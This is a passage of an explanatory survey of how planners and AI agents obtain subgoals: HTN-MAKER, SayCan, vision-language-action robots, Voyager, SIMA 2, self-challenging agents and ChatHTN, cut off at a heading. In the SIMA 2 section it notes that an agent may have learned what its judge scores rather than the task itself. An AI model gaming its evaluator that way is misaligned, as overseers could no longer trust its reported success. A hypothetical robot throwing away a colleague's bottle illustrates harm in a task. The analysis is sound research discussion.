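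HTN-MAKER can learn subgoals that nobody specified. Hogg and Muñoz-Avila describe an example in which "deliver" is the only annotated task. A package is in a truck at one airport and has to get to another, so the plan is to unload the truck, load the plane, fly, and unload the plane. After the first action the package is at the first airport, which meets the definition of a delivery to that airport. From the whole plan, HTN-MAKER learns a method that delivers a package to an airport and then delivers it from there to its destination. The airport became a subgoal because the example plan unloads the package there and the annotator's definition counts that as a delivery.

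The source of the example plans supplies the steps, but HTN-MAKER may drop some of them. In the 1998 travel domain, for example, it might be given a plan in which a traveler boards the bus, buys a ticket and gets off in San Francisco. The annotated task is to be in San Francisco. Getting off the bus doesn't require a ticket, so regression skips the purchase, and the learned method is to get on and get off. The annotator could keep the purchase in the method by adding the ticket to the task's effects. If another example shows someone hitchhiking, HTN-MAKER will learn that too. The parse criterion still applies, but plans that include fare dodging or hitchhiking can now satisfy it.

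Skipping steps is usually desirable. A plan that delivers five packages contains many actions irrelevant to any given package, and a method for delivering one package should leave those actions out. But HTN-MAKER can't distinguish an irrelevant step from one that matters for reasons outside the operators and annotations.

### How many examples it takes

In their 2007 test, Hogg and Muñoz-Avila gave SHOP 100 random delivery problems and let HTN-MAKER learn from a classical planner's solution whenever SHOP failed. SHOP failed on an average of 5.75 problems, 3.75 of them among the first ten. The following year, Hogg and colleagues tried three domains with up to 75 training problems. Coverage quickly became almost complete in the delivery and satellite domains, but not in Blocks World, a standard domain about stacking blocks.

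Hogg's dissertation has the largest tests. For each of five domains, Hogg generated 400 small problems, had a classical planner rather than a person solve them, and used 300 for learning and 100 for testing. The table gives results for the version that generalizes more freely. Its method counts are averages over five random splits. The last two columns show the number of methods with and without a procedure that discards any method made redundant by a more general one.

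| Domain | Test problems solved | Methods, with discarding | Methods, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | about 80% after 5 examples, nearly all after 300 | 146 | 1,001 |
| Package delivery | all after at most 62 examples | 42 | 230 |
| Passenger flights with limited fuel | at least 90% after 4 examples, all after 10 | 11 | 4,212 |
| Satellite imaging | nearly all without discarding, noticeably fewer with it | 20 | 66 |
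| Mars rovers | slowest to improve, still incomplete after 300 | 152 | 764 |

A few examples can cover many problems because most problems in these domains can be solved with the same few strategies. The rest are special cases. Hogg counts 21 situations for a single package, depending on which city it is in, whether it is at an airport and whether a vehicle is there. HTN-MAKER can sometimes learn how to handle several of them from one example, but the planner may be stuck in a situation that no example covered. The choice of examples therefore partly determines which methods the planner has, as an author does by deciding which methods to write. It also affects whether anyone can check the result, since a person can read 11 methods about passenger flights but is unlikely to read 4,212.

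More examples don't always help. In the satellite domain, one version's coverage fell after the 182nd example. Hogg suspects that a new, more general method had replaced an older one near the top of the list. The planner tries methods in order, so it could keep applying the new method without making progress and never reach the one that worked.

Hogg also compared the learned methods with hand-written ones on much larger problems. The methods learned from deliveries of at most eight packages solved 94% of the larger delivery problems, some with hundreds of packages, within an hour each. The hand-written methods solved all of them in roughly half the time. The gap was much wider for the Mars rovers, where the planner handled one request at a time and could send a rover back and forth to the same place. Hogg had reduced these repeat trips in the hand-written version by inventing extra tasks.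 HTN-MAKER can't invent tasks, because it learns methods only for those on the annotator's list.

### Good methods that combine badly

Hogg proves that the methods learned from one example can always solve the problem in that example, since the planner can repeat the steps of the example plan. This guarantee doesn't extend to combinations of methods from different examples. Hogg's dissertation also shows that the general form of the algorithm is not sound, although the 2008 paper had reported a proof that HTN-MAKER was.

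The counterexample uses three blocks, A, B and C, and two annotated tasks. One task is to build a three-block pile, with A on B and B on C. The other only requires A to be on B.

In the first example, a robot arm is holding B. It puts B on C, picks up A and puts A on B. HTN-MAKER learns that one way to build the three-block pile is to put B on C and then perform the task of getting A onto B.

In the second example, B is already on C. The arm moves B to the table, picks up A and puts it on B. Moving B was unnecessary, but the task only requires A to be on B, so the plan succeeds. HTN-MAKER learns that one way to get A onto B is to take B off whatever it is on and continue from there.

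Now the planner has to build the three-block pile, starting with B in the arm. It uses the first method and puts B on C. For the remaining subtask it may choose the second method, which takes B off C, puts it on the table and places A on B. The task list is then empty, so the planner returns this as a correct plan, although B is not on C.

The cause lies in the condition that an action must not delete any fact in the goal. When HTN-MAKER learned to build the three-block pile, it regressed the goal through "get A onto B" as a single step. It could not check the condition for that step, because an annotated task lists the facts it brings about but not the facts it may delete. The subtask left B on C in the first example but not in the second. HTN-MAKER used the annotator's definition of success to filter the examples during learning, but the planner did not apply it again when combining the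 methods.

Hogg gives two remedies. HTN-MAKER can end every method with a check that the task's effects hold, an idea ChatHTN also uses. Alternatively, it can learn only methods that consist of actions, optionally followed by the method's own task again. The second remedy rules out the dangerous combination but would also rule out the method that delivers a package to the airport first.

In Hogg's experiments, the check never had to stop an incorrect plan. This is some evidence that the problem is rare, but the tasks were well chosen. In Blocks World, for example, Hogg replaced the piles with tasks for placing single blocks and ordered them from the bottom up, so that finishing one wouldn't undo another. A less careful annotator would need the check more.

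### Learning with fewer annotations

Someone still has to write the annotated tasks, and later researchers have tried to remove this job. In *Automatically Learning HTN Methods from Landmarks*, Li, Nau and colleagues (2024) generate the tasks from landmarks, the facts that any solution must make true at some point, which GoDeL also uses as subgoals. Their program, CurricuLAMA, turns each landmark into an annotated task, has a classical planner reach the landmarks one after another, and learns from the resulting plan much as HTN-MAKER does. In five domains, with 150 training problems each, it learned about as quickly as HTN-MAKER. Whoever sets the goals of the training problems now defines success, and the subgoals come from the structure of those problems.

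*Learning HTNs from Visual Demonstration with Vision-Language Models* (La, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) replaces symbolic example plans with video. Its system, Vision2HTN, gives video frames and descriptions of the available actions to a model that handles both images and text, and the model writes the tasks and methods. A parser checks the syntax, and a language model corrects any errors. Vision2HTN doesn't use goal regression, so it can't guarantee that a method's preconditions are sufficient for its steps to work.

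La and colleagues tested three models on Blocks World and on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They measured how often a planner could find a plan using the generated methods. Results were much better in Blocks World, where the models did better on average without video. La and colleagues think the models may have known this popular domain from their training data. In Overcooked, videos of cooks working together helped with some of the problems that required cooperation.

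A person still had to supply the action descriptions, the prompt and the test problems. They could also supply a list of predefined tasks, which made little difference to success in Blocks World but significantly raised the success rate on easy and intermediate problems in Overcooked. The list was therefore most useful in the domain where the model was least able to write a good one. In *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience*, a language model produces the example plans, but Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2026) still give the learner annotated tasks and operators.

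Of the 141 sets of methods for Overcooked, 63 couldn't solve a single test problem, and a person also had to find out why. La and colleagues inspected these 63 sets and found that 30 left out at least one of the available actions, in some cases cooking. They expect such inspection to become impractical as domains get more complex and more sets are generated.

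## SayCan: a language model choosing among a robot's fixed skills

SayCan, a robot system that Google researchers built in 2022, used a language model to help choose the robot's next action from a list that engineers had fixed. The model could arrange these subgoals in a new order for each request, but it couldn't invent new ones. Its role was much smaller than in Vision2HTN, where a model writes a whole hierarchy of tasks and methods.

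Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) restricted the language model because it had no information about what the robot could do. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* gives the example of a user who has spilled a drink and asks a kitchen robot for help. A language model might suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the kitchen has none or the robot can't use one. Asked how a robot would bring someone an apple, the model might answer that the robot should go to a shop. These answers are reasonable, but a one-armed robot that has only learned to move things around a kitchen can't carry them out.

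### The selection rule

A skill in SayCan has three parts: a controller that moves the robot, a short description such as "pick up the sponge", and an estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed in the current situation. (The written procedures called Agent Skills share little with these except the name.)

The language model doesn't write its answer freely. It assigns a probability to each description on the list, as the next step of a plan. For an instruction *i*, a current state *s* and a skill with description *ℓ*, the score is

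score(ℓ) = p(ℓ is a useful next step | i, steps so far) × p(the skill succeeds | s, ℓ).

If a failed skill makes no progress, this product is proportional to the chance that the skill will move the task forward. The robot performs the skill with the highest score, then SayCan adds that skill's description to the plan and scores the skills again. The list of skills includes "done", and the loop ends when "done" has the highest score.

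For picking things up, the success estimate came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The reward was 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure, so the expected reward works as a probability of success. The raw values needed adjusting, so the researchers treated values of 0.2 or less as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain, and scaled those in between.

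Suppose the robot is by a table with an apple but no sponge, and the user asks for help with a spill. The numbers below are invented, except the success value of 0.1 for "done", which SayCan used.

| Skill | Useful next step? (language model) | Will it succeed? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.95 | **0.285** |
| Go to the trash can | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
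| Pick up the apple | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Done | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

The language model scores "pick up the sponge" highest, but SayCan doesn't choose it because no sponge is within reach. It chooses "find a sponge" instead, and the robot drives to the sponge. In the next round, SayCan blocks "find a sponge" because the robot has just done it. The estimate for picking up the sponge has also risen, so SayCan chooses that skill. The real system responded to a spill with a similar plan: find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the user, done.

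"Done" has a small fixed value so that the loop stops when no feasible skill is left. The rule can therefore select "done" when the robot has finished or when it is stuck, without distinguishing the two.

In practice, only picking used a learned estimate of success. For going somewhere, the estimate depended on distance, measured on a scale of 100 meters, so everything in a kitchen should score close to 1. For putting something down, it was always 1, because the language model already accounted for the robot having to hold something first. The choice of these two kinds of skill therefore depended mostly on the language model.

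### What the experiments found

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan, using Google's PaLM as the language model, on 101 instructions in a kitchen with 15 objects and five known locations. The instructions ranged from "let go of the coke can" to requests that took ten or more steps. Three people rated each plan, and three rated a video of each attempt. A plan or attempt counted as a success if at least two of its three raters approved.

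In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of the instructions and successfully carried out 74% of them. In a real office kitchen, the planning rate fell only slightly, to 81%, while the execution rate fell to 60%.

Without the success estimates, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. Adding the estimates therefore roughly halved the share of wrong plans, from 33% to 16%. The paper's introduction describes this kind of grounding as nearly doubling performance, which is too strong for these totals. The largest difference was on 11 instructions that tested whether SayCan took account of the robot's situation, such as whether it was already holding the can. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly with the estimates and 18% without. The estimates ought to matter most on such instructions, because the language model received no images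 of the kitchen.

In another variant, the model wrote its steps freely and a program replaced each with the most similar skill on the list. The resulting plans were correct 74% of the time. Since this variant also used a fixed list, SayCan's better results came partly from knowing which skills were feasible at the moment.

The language model caused 65% of the planning errors, and the success estimates caused the other 35%. On long tasks, the model often chose "done" too early, for example after the robot had brought only one of two things the user asked for. These results come from a 2022 language model, so they're a poor guide to how well a current one would order the same skills.

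### Who could stop a bad step

Engineers decided what could be a subgoal. They had defined 551 skills but used only those that were reliable and useful in longer tasks. Opening drawers was too inconsistent. To add drawer skills in a separate test, they put them on the list, supplied success estimates and wrote a few examples for the prompt. SayCan then planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but carried out only 33%, mostly because the robot didn't open the drawer wide enough or close it fully. The language model could not add skills itself, whereas Voyager, a later Minecraft agent, can.

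The engineers also influenced the order of skills through 17 worked examples in the prompt. One showed how to throw away a coffee cup: find it, pick it up, go to the trash can, put it down. This looks a lot like an HTN method, but the model could depart from it. The examples could also have unwanted effects, such as biasing the model toward apples if they mentioned apples too often. Nothing restricted how skills could be combined, so SayCan's skill list worked like a list of permitted tools, with no parse criterion.

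The success estimates could rule out a skill only if the robot was unlikely to carry it out. SayCan struggled with requests like "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". If the language model scored picking up the apple highest, the success estimate couldn't correct the mistake, because the robot was able to pick up an apple. Ahn and colleagues improved the model's proposals by having it write a short explanation of the request before scoring the skills, but this didn't change how the success estimates worked.

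The same gap would matter more if the mistake couldn't be undone. Suppose someone asks the robot to throw away everything on a table that has a colleague's full water bottle on it. The bottle is easy to grasp, so picking it up gets a high success estimate. Engineers could delete that skill, but then the robot couldn't bring anyone water. In the 1998 travel domain, an author could rule out hitchhiking even if getting a lift was easy, whereas SayCan's success estimate would only measure how easy it was.

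A third factor in the score, for whether people would accept the step, could fill this gap. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the score could include other kinds of information in the same way as feasibility, though they don't discuss permission. Someone would have to decide what was acceptable and supply the examples. Human raters made similar judgments about the robot's movements, marking demonstrations in which it hit something or disturbed irrelevant objects, and the team left these out of the training data. This affected how the robot performed a skill but didn't give SayCan a way to reject a skill as unacceptable.

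SayCan had no reliable way to judge whether a step had worked. It added each skill to the plan after running it, even if the skill had failed, for example because the robot dropped a sponge it was meant to pick up. The next estimates of each skill's chance of success might reflect the accident, but the plan given to the language model would still include picking up the sponge as a completed step. The SayCan paper acknowledges this weakness and points to a follow-up, Inner Monologue, which passes reports from success detectors or people back to the language model.

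### Where current robots get their subtasks

Many robot systems of 2025 and 2026 use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. In hierarchical versions, a high-level part first chooses a subtask and a low-level part carries it out. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, writes this as

π(A | o) = π_low(A | I, q, z) × π_high(z | I, ℓ),

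where *A* is a short sequence of movements, *o* is everything the robot has to go on, *I* is the images, *q* is the position of the robot's own body, *ℓ* is the user's instruction and *z* is the intermediate goal. The high-level part can use earlier images as well as the current one. The goal *z* may be a phrase, but it can also be a path across the image, a picture of the desired result or a rough motion command. In this formulation, the user's instruction reaches only the high-level part. The low-level part therefore can't notice that a subtask doesn't serve the request.

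Some high-level models learn subtasks from human-readable labels. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) uses a dataset that divides each instruction into smaller ones, and trains a high-level model to predict them. The low-level model learns from the dataset's smaller instructions and receives the predicted ones at run time. It also receives the overall instruction, unlike the low-level model in the survey's formula.

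The robotics company Physical Intelligence has tried several ways of generating subtasks. In *Hi Robot* (2025), a vision-language model writes short commands for a low-level model, either at set intervals or when the user gives new feedback. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), π0.5 is a single model that predicts a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements. In π0.7 (April 2026), a high-level policy turns the task into subtask instructions, and the company can add generated pictures of the subgoal.

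A person can also coach π0.7 through an unfamiliar task one instruction at a time. The Decoder reports that these sessions can then be used to train a high-level policy to give the instructions itself. The robot thus learns the coach's breakdown of the task, much as HTN-MAKER learned methods from example plans. According to BusinessGhana, Sergey Levine, who also worked on SayCan, told reporters that π0.7 couldn't make toast from a single command but could if someone walked it through the steps. In an early test with an air fryer, the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after the team spent half an hour improving its explanation of the task.

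Google DeepMind's robots use free text most openly. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes an "orchestrator", which plans and talks to the user, and an action model, which moves the robot. To pack a suitcase for London, the orchestrator checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then gives instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The action model splits this into steps of a few seconds, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe, and sometimes into single movements of the gripper. Because the action model accepts open-vocabulary instructions, the orchestrator doesn't have to choose from a list of phrases.

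With free text, the orchestrator can produce an instruction for something the action model never learned to do. SayCan could not, because it chose only from a fixed list of skills. In the Google DeepMind team's evaluation on eight long tasks, the combined failure rate from wrong plans and wrong instructions was 25.5% when a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the orchestrator, and 9% with a model specialized for robots. The total failure rate fell from 44.5% to 22%.

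Fixed lists are still used one level down, as the tools an orchestrator can call. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers declare the available controls as tools for this orchestrator, which was released in July 2026. In their demonstration with Boston Dynamics' robot Spot, the tools are functions for navigating and moving the arm, which resemble SayCan's skills. But a tool can also be a whole VLA model that accepts any sentence, and a list containing only that tool hardly limits the subgoals.

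These systems also judge and revise subtasks more actively than SayCan did. In the 2025 system, the orchestrator decides when a step is complete. With the specialized model, ending a step too early or too late accounted for 4 percentage points of the 22% total failure rate. The action model can also change the plan. When a bottle slipped from a humanoid robot's right hand and landed near its left, the next subtask was to pick it up with the left hand. The high-level policy in *τ0-VLA* (2026) can accept its first proposal or spend more computation before choosing a subtask. ER 2 tracks progress on continuous video. It put frames into the correct one of five progress bands only 57.4% of the time, but it identified when a key event happened with 91.3% accuracy.

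Newer systems can also veto a step for more reasons. The safety tests for Gemini Robotics 1.5 include written limits, such as using both arms for anything over 10 kg and never lifting more than 20 kg. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stops a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. They also introduce a benchmark that tests whether an orchestrator enforces safety constraints, checks feasibility and asks a person when something is unclear. An orchestrator can therefore reject a step that the robot could easily perform, which SayCan's success estimates could not do. But it is often judging its own proposal, whereas SayCan's estimates came from outside the language model. Separate safety systems, such as collision avoidance, still operate underneath, but they would not stop the robot from throwing away a colleague's water bottle if it could do so without a collision.

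## Voyager: a language model setting its own tasks in Minecraft

SayCan's language model chose among skills that engineers had built. Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, uses the language model GPT-4, without retraining it, to propose tasks, write programs to carry them out and judge whether the programs succeeded.

Minecraft suits this experiment because the game has no set goal. Players gather materials and turn them into tools, food and other items, many of which require earlier ones. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron, and an iron one to mine diamonds.

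### How Voyager works

Voyager's *automatic curriculum* prompts GPT-4 for the next task. The prompt lists the agent's inventory, health, hunger and position, the blocks and creatures nearby, the terrain, the time of day, and the tasks the agent has completed or failed. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, adds background by generating questions and answering them, such as how to find food in a jungle. GPT-4 then writes brief reasoning and names one task, which might be to get a wood log if the agent's inventory is empty.

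GPT-4 then writes a program for the task. Its prompt includes the five most relevant programs from the *skill library*, where Voyager keeps programs that have worked. Voyager runs the new program and collects any programming errors and messages from the game, such as a message that the agent needs two more planks to make a stick. When GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an acacia axe, it got an error because no such item exists, and its next version crafted a wooden axe.

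After the program runs, a separate call to GPT-4, the critic, receives the task and the agent's state. It judges whether the task succeeded and, if not, gives advice. GPT-4 has up to four attempts to write a successful program. If they all fail, Voyager adds the task to the list of failures and asks the curriculum for another one, though the curriculum can propose the failed task again later.

If the critic approves, the program goes into the library, and later programs can call it. The library looks a lot like a set of HTN methods. For instance, the stored program for making planks checks whether the agent has a log and, if not, calls the program for mining one.

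HTN-MAKER works out a method's preconditions from the descriptions of the actions, while Voyager relies on whatever checks GPT-4 wrote. The planks program, for example, has a bug: it chooses the type of plank from the log it found at the start and doesn't look again after mining a new one. If the agent starts without a log, the program mines one and then fails to make the planks. The critic approves a program after a single success, so a mistake in a part that didn't run can easily get into the library.

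### What the authors still fixed

The curriculum's standing instruction is to "discover as many diverse things as possible". It also includes the goals of accomplishing diverse tasks and becoming the world's best Minecraft player, but it specifies no item to get and no stopping point. The three main runs diverged considerably. One produced a pufferfish and an ender pearl, another amethyst and a spyglass, and the third a clock and a diamond sword.

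The rest of the prompt is more restrictive. Each task has to be a short phrase, such as an instruction to mine a certain number of blocks, and should be novel but not too hard. GPT-4 must not suggest building a shelter, even at night, because the agent is supposed to keep exploring. GPT-4 also has to avoid tasks that involve placing, building, planting or trading, since Voyager can't see the screen and the critic would have trouble checking them. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a follow-up project, notes that the prompt concentrates on collecting resources, from wood to diamond.

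These rules are only text in a prompt, and Voyager's algorithm has no step that rejects a task for breaking them. SHOP, by contrast, can't return a plan that its methods don't produce.

The authors also wrote the commands for exploring, mining, crafting, smelting and fighting that GPT-4's programs use. If the agent dies, it comes back to life with everything it was carrying, so a badly chosen task wastes little more than time.

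The critic's evidence is often indirect. In one example in its prompt, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as proof that the agent has killed a zombie. The critic receives the inventory only after the attempt, so flesh left over from an earlier fight would look the same. The critic also missed a success when it failed to recognize spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

The curriculum occasionally proposed impossible tasks, such as obtaining a copper sword, which did not exist in the game at the time. When the agent fails such a task, Voyager adds it to a list of tasks that are "too hard", which also includes tasks the agent could manage later.

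People can take over checking Voyager's work or setting its tasks. In a demonstration, Voyager built a house and a portal to another part of the game while people criticized its work or gave it the steps one at a time. It couldn't have checked these structures by itself.

### Generated against authored tasks

Wang and colleagues ran Voyager three times, for 160 rounds of prompting each time. It found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as Auto-GPT, the best of the three other agents they adapted for Minecraft. Auto-GPT found 11, 22 and 25 items in its three runs, and the other two agents never found more than five. The next table shows how many rounds it took to reach each level of tools, averaged over the successful runs.

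| Tools | Voyager | Voyager without its library | Auto-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 6 | 7 | 92 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 | 94 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 | 135 |
| Diamond | 102 (one run of three) | never | never |

These figures are dated because they come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The comparisons between versions of Voyager are still informative because each one changes a single part of the system and keeps the same model.

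In one comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced the automatic curriculum with a random one, which chose each new task from 101 items that Voyager had obtained. The number of items found fell by 93%, which would be a drop from the 63 items above to four or five.

Every item on the random list was obtainable, so the drop mostly shows how much the order of tasks matters. An agent that has to make a diamond sword before it owns a pickaxe will waste its attempts. GPT-4 evidently knew enough about Minecraft to put tasks in a workable order and adjust them to what the agent had. But a random order is a very weak baseline. A better one, which also wouldn't need a language model, would pick at random among items whose ingredients the agent already had.

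The other comparison used a curriculum written by hand, so it directly tested generated tasks against authored ones. The curriculum had ten steps: mine three logs, craft a crafting table, craft a wooden pickaxe, mine 11 cobblestones, craft a stone pickaxe, craft a furnace, mine three pieces of iron ore, smelt them, craft an iron pickaxe, and mine a diamond. The agent again found fewer items than it did with the automatic curriculum. Wang and colleagues add that such a list takes expertise to write and ignores the agent's current situation.

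This result is weak evidence about whether people or models choose better tasks. The score counts how many different items an agent obtains, but the list was written to get one diamond. An agent that carried out all ten steps perfectly would end up with about a dozen kinds of item, plus anything else it picked up on the way. The automatic curriculum had an advantage because its instruction closely matched the score. Voyager was less impressive at the list's own goal, obtaining a diamond in only one of its three main runs.

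A fairer test would count diamonds as well as items, or ask a Minecraft expert to write a hundred tasks aimed at variety. It would also let the expert write conditions, which the ten-step list lacks. An HTN author, for example, can write one method for an agent in a forest and another for an agent in a desert. Wang and colleagues are right that a fixed list can't adapt, but human authors aren't limited to fixed lists.

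The comparison does support their point about effort. A person would have to keep adding tasks to the list for an agent that never stops exploring, while GPT-4 can propose a new task whenever the agent needs one.

Removing the critic reduced the number of items Voyager discovered by 73%, because the system then had no check on whether to move on to a new task or retry the current one. This shows that a fallible judge was much better than none, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare it with an independent judge.

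Voyager also attempted four goals that people had chosen, which were to obtain a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. The agent started in a new world with nothing, and GPT-4 broke each goal into subgoals. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts. Without the library it still succeeded in 11, but it took longer, needing 36 rounds instead of 19 for the pickaxe, for example. Auto-GPT failed all 12 on its own and succeeded in four when it could use Voyager's library. The stored programs were therefore useful even for goals that the curriculum hadn't proposed.

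### Task lists that drifted or looped

Other agents of spring 2023 wrote their own task lists for office work and programming. Fortune (2023) reported that Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, created BabyAGI while trying to automate a whole start-up, then realized it would work better as an agent for carrying out tasks. BabyAGI carries out the first task on its list, uses the result to write new tasks, reorders the list and starts again, in a loop with no natural end.

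A reviewer for Tom's Hardware tried BabyAGI and Auto-GPT and found no practical use that either did well. Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, reported that Auto-GPT often got stuck in loops and ran for long periods without results. Developers blamed its memory, since an agent that doesn't know it has finished a subtask may well start it again. Voyager was partly protected against this because every request for a new task listed the completed and failed ones.

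Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, saw the same problem in an agent that could choose its own tasks and write notes to a file. Sometimes it did not record a completed task, or recorded the result without the task, and then proposed the task again in the next run. When they encouraged it to explore, it often kept rereading the same files. Its tasks became most varied when it stored each task together with the actions and the outcome.

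With no user to guide it, this agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a prime number checker and several programs for checking square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in training data. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent changed its choices, but it didn't save the request, so the effect soon wore off.

The model was small, with four billion parameters, so larger models may well remember more and choose better. But a model's training probably affects its choices at any size. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents that received no task. They settled into building projects, investigating themselves or philosophizing, and different families of models tended toward different activities.

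### Agents that set their own practice tasks

Voyager learns by adding programs to a library, and GPT-4 itself stays the same. In some newer systems, a model sets practice tasks and the agent's own model is then trained on the attempts. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes one such system, whose agent plays 3D games using only the screen, keyboard and mouse. One Gemini model sets tasks that seem achievable from the current position. The agent, also a Gemini model, tries them, and a third model scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

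They tested the method in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent hadn't trained on. For the first experiment, people supplied a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. The agent initially completed less than a quarter of the tasks, but it completed all of them after several rounds of training. Its average score eventually exceeded that of people who had played the game for several hours.

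However, the same Gemini-based judge provided both the training scores and these results, so the agent may partly have learned what that judge scores highly rather than how to do the tasks. The second experiment is better evidence. Gemini now chose the practice tasks, concentrating on the agent's weak skills, such as using the crafting menu. People then gave the trained agent step-by-step instructions for advancing in the game. It got much further than the original agent and built a shelter within an hour.

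The two experiments used different measures, so they don't show whether Gemini's tasks were better practice than the human ones. People still chose the general direction by telling the task setter to focus on skills that help a player progress.

The training method also worked in realistic scenes generated by another model, Genie 3. After practicing in urban scenes, the agent improved on most test tasks in natural scenes.

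In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) used ordinary code for more of the judging. Their model, the small Llama-3.1-8B, explores a set of tools, such as those of an online shop, then writes a practice task, a program that checks for success, an example solution, and three examples of failure. The system discards the task unless the program accepts the solution and rejects all three failures, a filter that only 5.2% of tasks passed.

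The filters catch different mistakes. Many of the model's unfiltered tasks were impossible, such as returning an order that didn't exist. Requiring a working solution removed many of these, but tasks with checks so lenient that almost anything passed were more likely to get through. The examples of failure caught those. One of the researchers inspected 50 attempts at the remaining tasks and found no false successes, but some instructions still left out necessary information, such as which order to return.

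Training on these tasks raised the model's average success rate on four existing sets of test tasks from 12.0% to 23.5%. With an earlier method, in which the model judged success itself, the rate reached only 12.9%. That method also wrote its tasks without exploring first, so the difference can't be attributed to the code checks alone.

Designers can also limit which tasks a model can choose. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), a model uses a video of agents fighting to pick an "interesting" next task that isn't too advanced. It must choose from a list of maps and difficulty levels, much as SayCan's model chose from a list of skills. Under the prompt's rules, it should also change the map or adjust the difficulty, raising it if the agents win more than about 70% of the time and lowering it if they win less than about 30%.

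In *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) compare 19 systems that generate practice tasks for robots and simulated agents. All check at least partly that a task is valid, for example that its code runs. About half check whether the agent can learn it. Only one checks, and only in part, whether the task is relevant to the abilities the agent is meant to acquire. Dong and colleagues also warn that systematic errors can go unnoticed when the model that generates tasks and the one that evaluates them share biases.

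Task relevance hardly mattered for Voyager, because any new item counted as progress. It matters more for a household robot, which could practice thousands of valid, learnable tasks and still not learn the ones its owner needs.

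## ChatHTN: a planner that asks a language model for missing methods

Voyager used GPT-4 both to write its programs and to judge them. ChatHTN, a planner from 2025, uses a language model for much less. A person writes the tasks, methods and operators, as in any HTN domain, and the planner queries the model only when none of those methods applies. An ordinary program then checks the model's suggestions.

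### The algorithm

ChatHTN works through its task list as SHOP does until it reaches a compound task for which no method leads to a plan. SHOP would then backtrack, but ChatHTN sends the task to ChatGPT and puts the answer on the task list where a method's subtasks would go.

In the delivery example, the planner got stuck at airport A because nobody had written a flight method. In a similar example by Muñoz-Avila and colleagues, ChatHTN sends ChatGPT two prompts at this point. The first contains the operators, the current state and the annotated task, and requests a step-by-step breakdown without new operators. The second requests the same breakdown as a bare list of operator names with their arguments. ChatGPT answers "load the plane, fly, unload", and ChatHTN returns to the author's methods for the second truck leg.

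ChatHTN also queries ChatGPT when the author wrote a method for the situation but that method failed later in planning. ChatGPT can therefore propose an alternative to a method that the author meant to be the only one.

After the subtasks of every compound task, ChatHTN adds a *verifier task*. This is a primitive task that changes nothing and has the compound task's effects as its preconditions. If u₁, …, uₖ are the subtasks of t, the task list changes from [t, t₁, …, tₙ] to

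[u₁, …, uₖ, verify t, t₁, …, tₙ].

For the flight, the verifier can run only if the package is at airport B. If ChatGPT's answer left out the unloading step, the package would still be on the plane, the verifier couldn't run, and the planner would reject the answer. If the answer loaded the package onto a plane that was somewhere else, the planner would reject it earlier, because the loading operator's preconditions would fail.

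### Sound but not complete

A planner is sound if every plan it returns accomplishes the tasks it was given. ChatHTN is sound however bad ChatGPT's answers are. Every compound task has a verifier right after its subtasks, and ChatHTN can remove the verifier from the task list only by running it, which requires the compound task's effects to hold at that moment. ChatHTN returns a plan only when the task list is empty, so the effects of every compound task must have held when its subtasks were finished.

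The guarantee applies when each task finishes, but not necessarily at the end of the plan. Suppose the task list contains two separate deliveries. ChatGPT's steps for the second could carry the first package away again, and the plan would still count as correct because the first verifier had already run. An author could prevent this by making both deliveries part of a larger task whose effects cover both packages.

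ChatHTN is incomplete, meaning it can fail to find a plan when one exists. SHOP has the same limitation, because it can get into infinite loops. ChatGPT's answers caused further loops, so Muñoz-Avila and colleagues made ChatHTN record each pair of state and task it meets and abandon any branch that repeats one. Even with the loops stopped, ChatHTN can miss a plan, because it can only check what ChatGPT generates, and ChatGPT may never generate a sequence that works.

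Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised to find that they had to verify their own methods too. These methods always produced correct plans when used alone, but not always when combined with ChatGPT's answers.

Hogg's block-stacking counterexample could also arise in ChatHTN if the author's method put B on C and left ChatGPT to get A onto B. An answer that took B off C first would still pass the check for getting A onto B, and only a verifier on the author's method for the whole pile would detect the mistake. The author's method assumed, without stating it, that nothing would move B, which was safe only while the author wrote everything else.

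### Tests with missing methods

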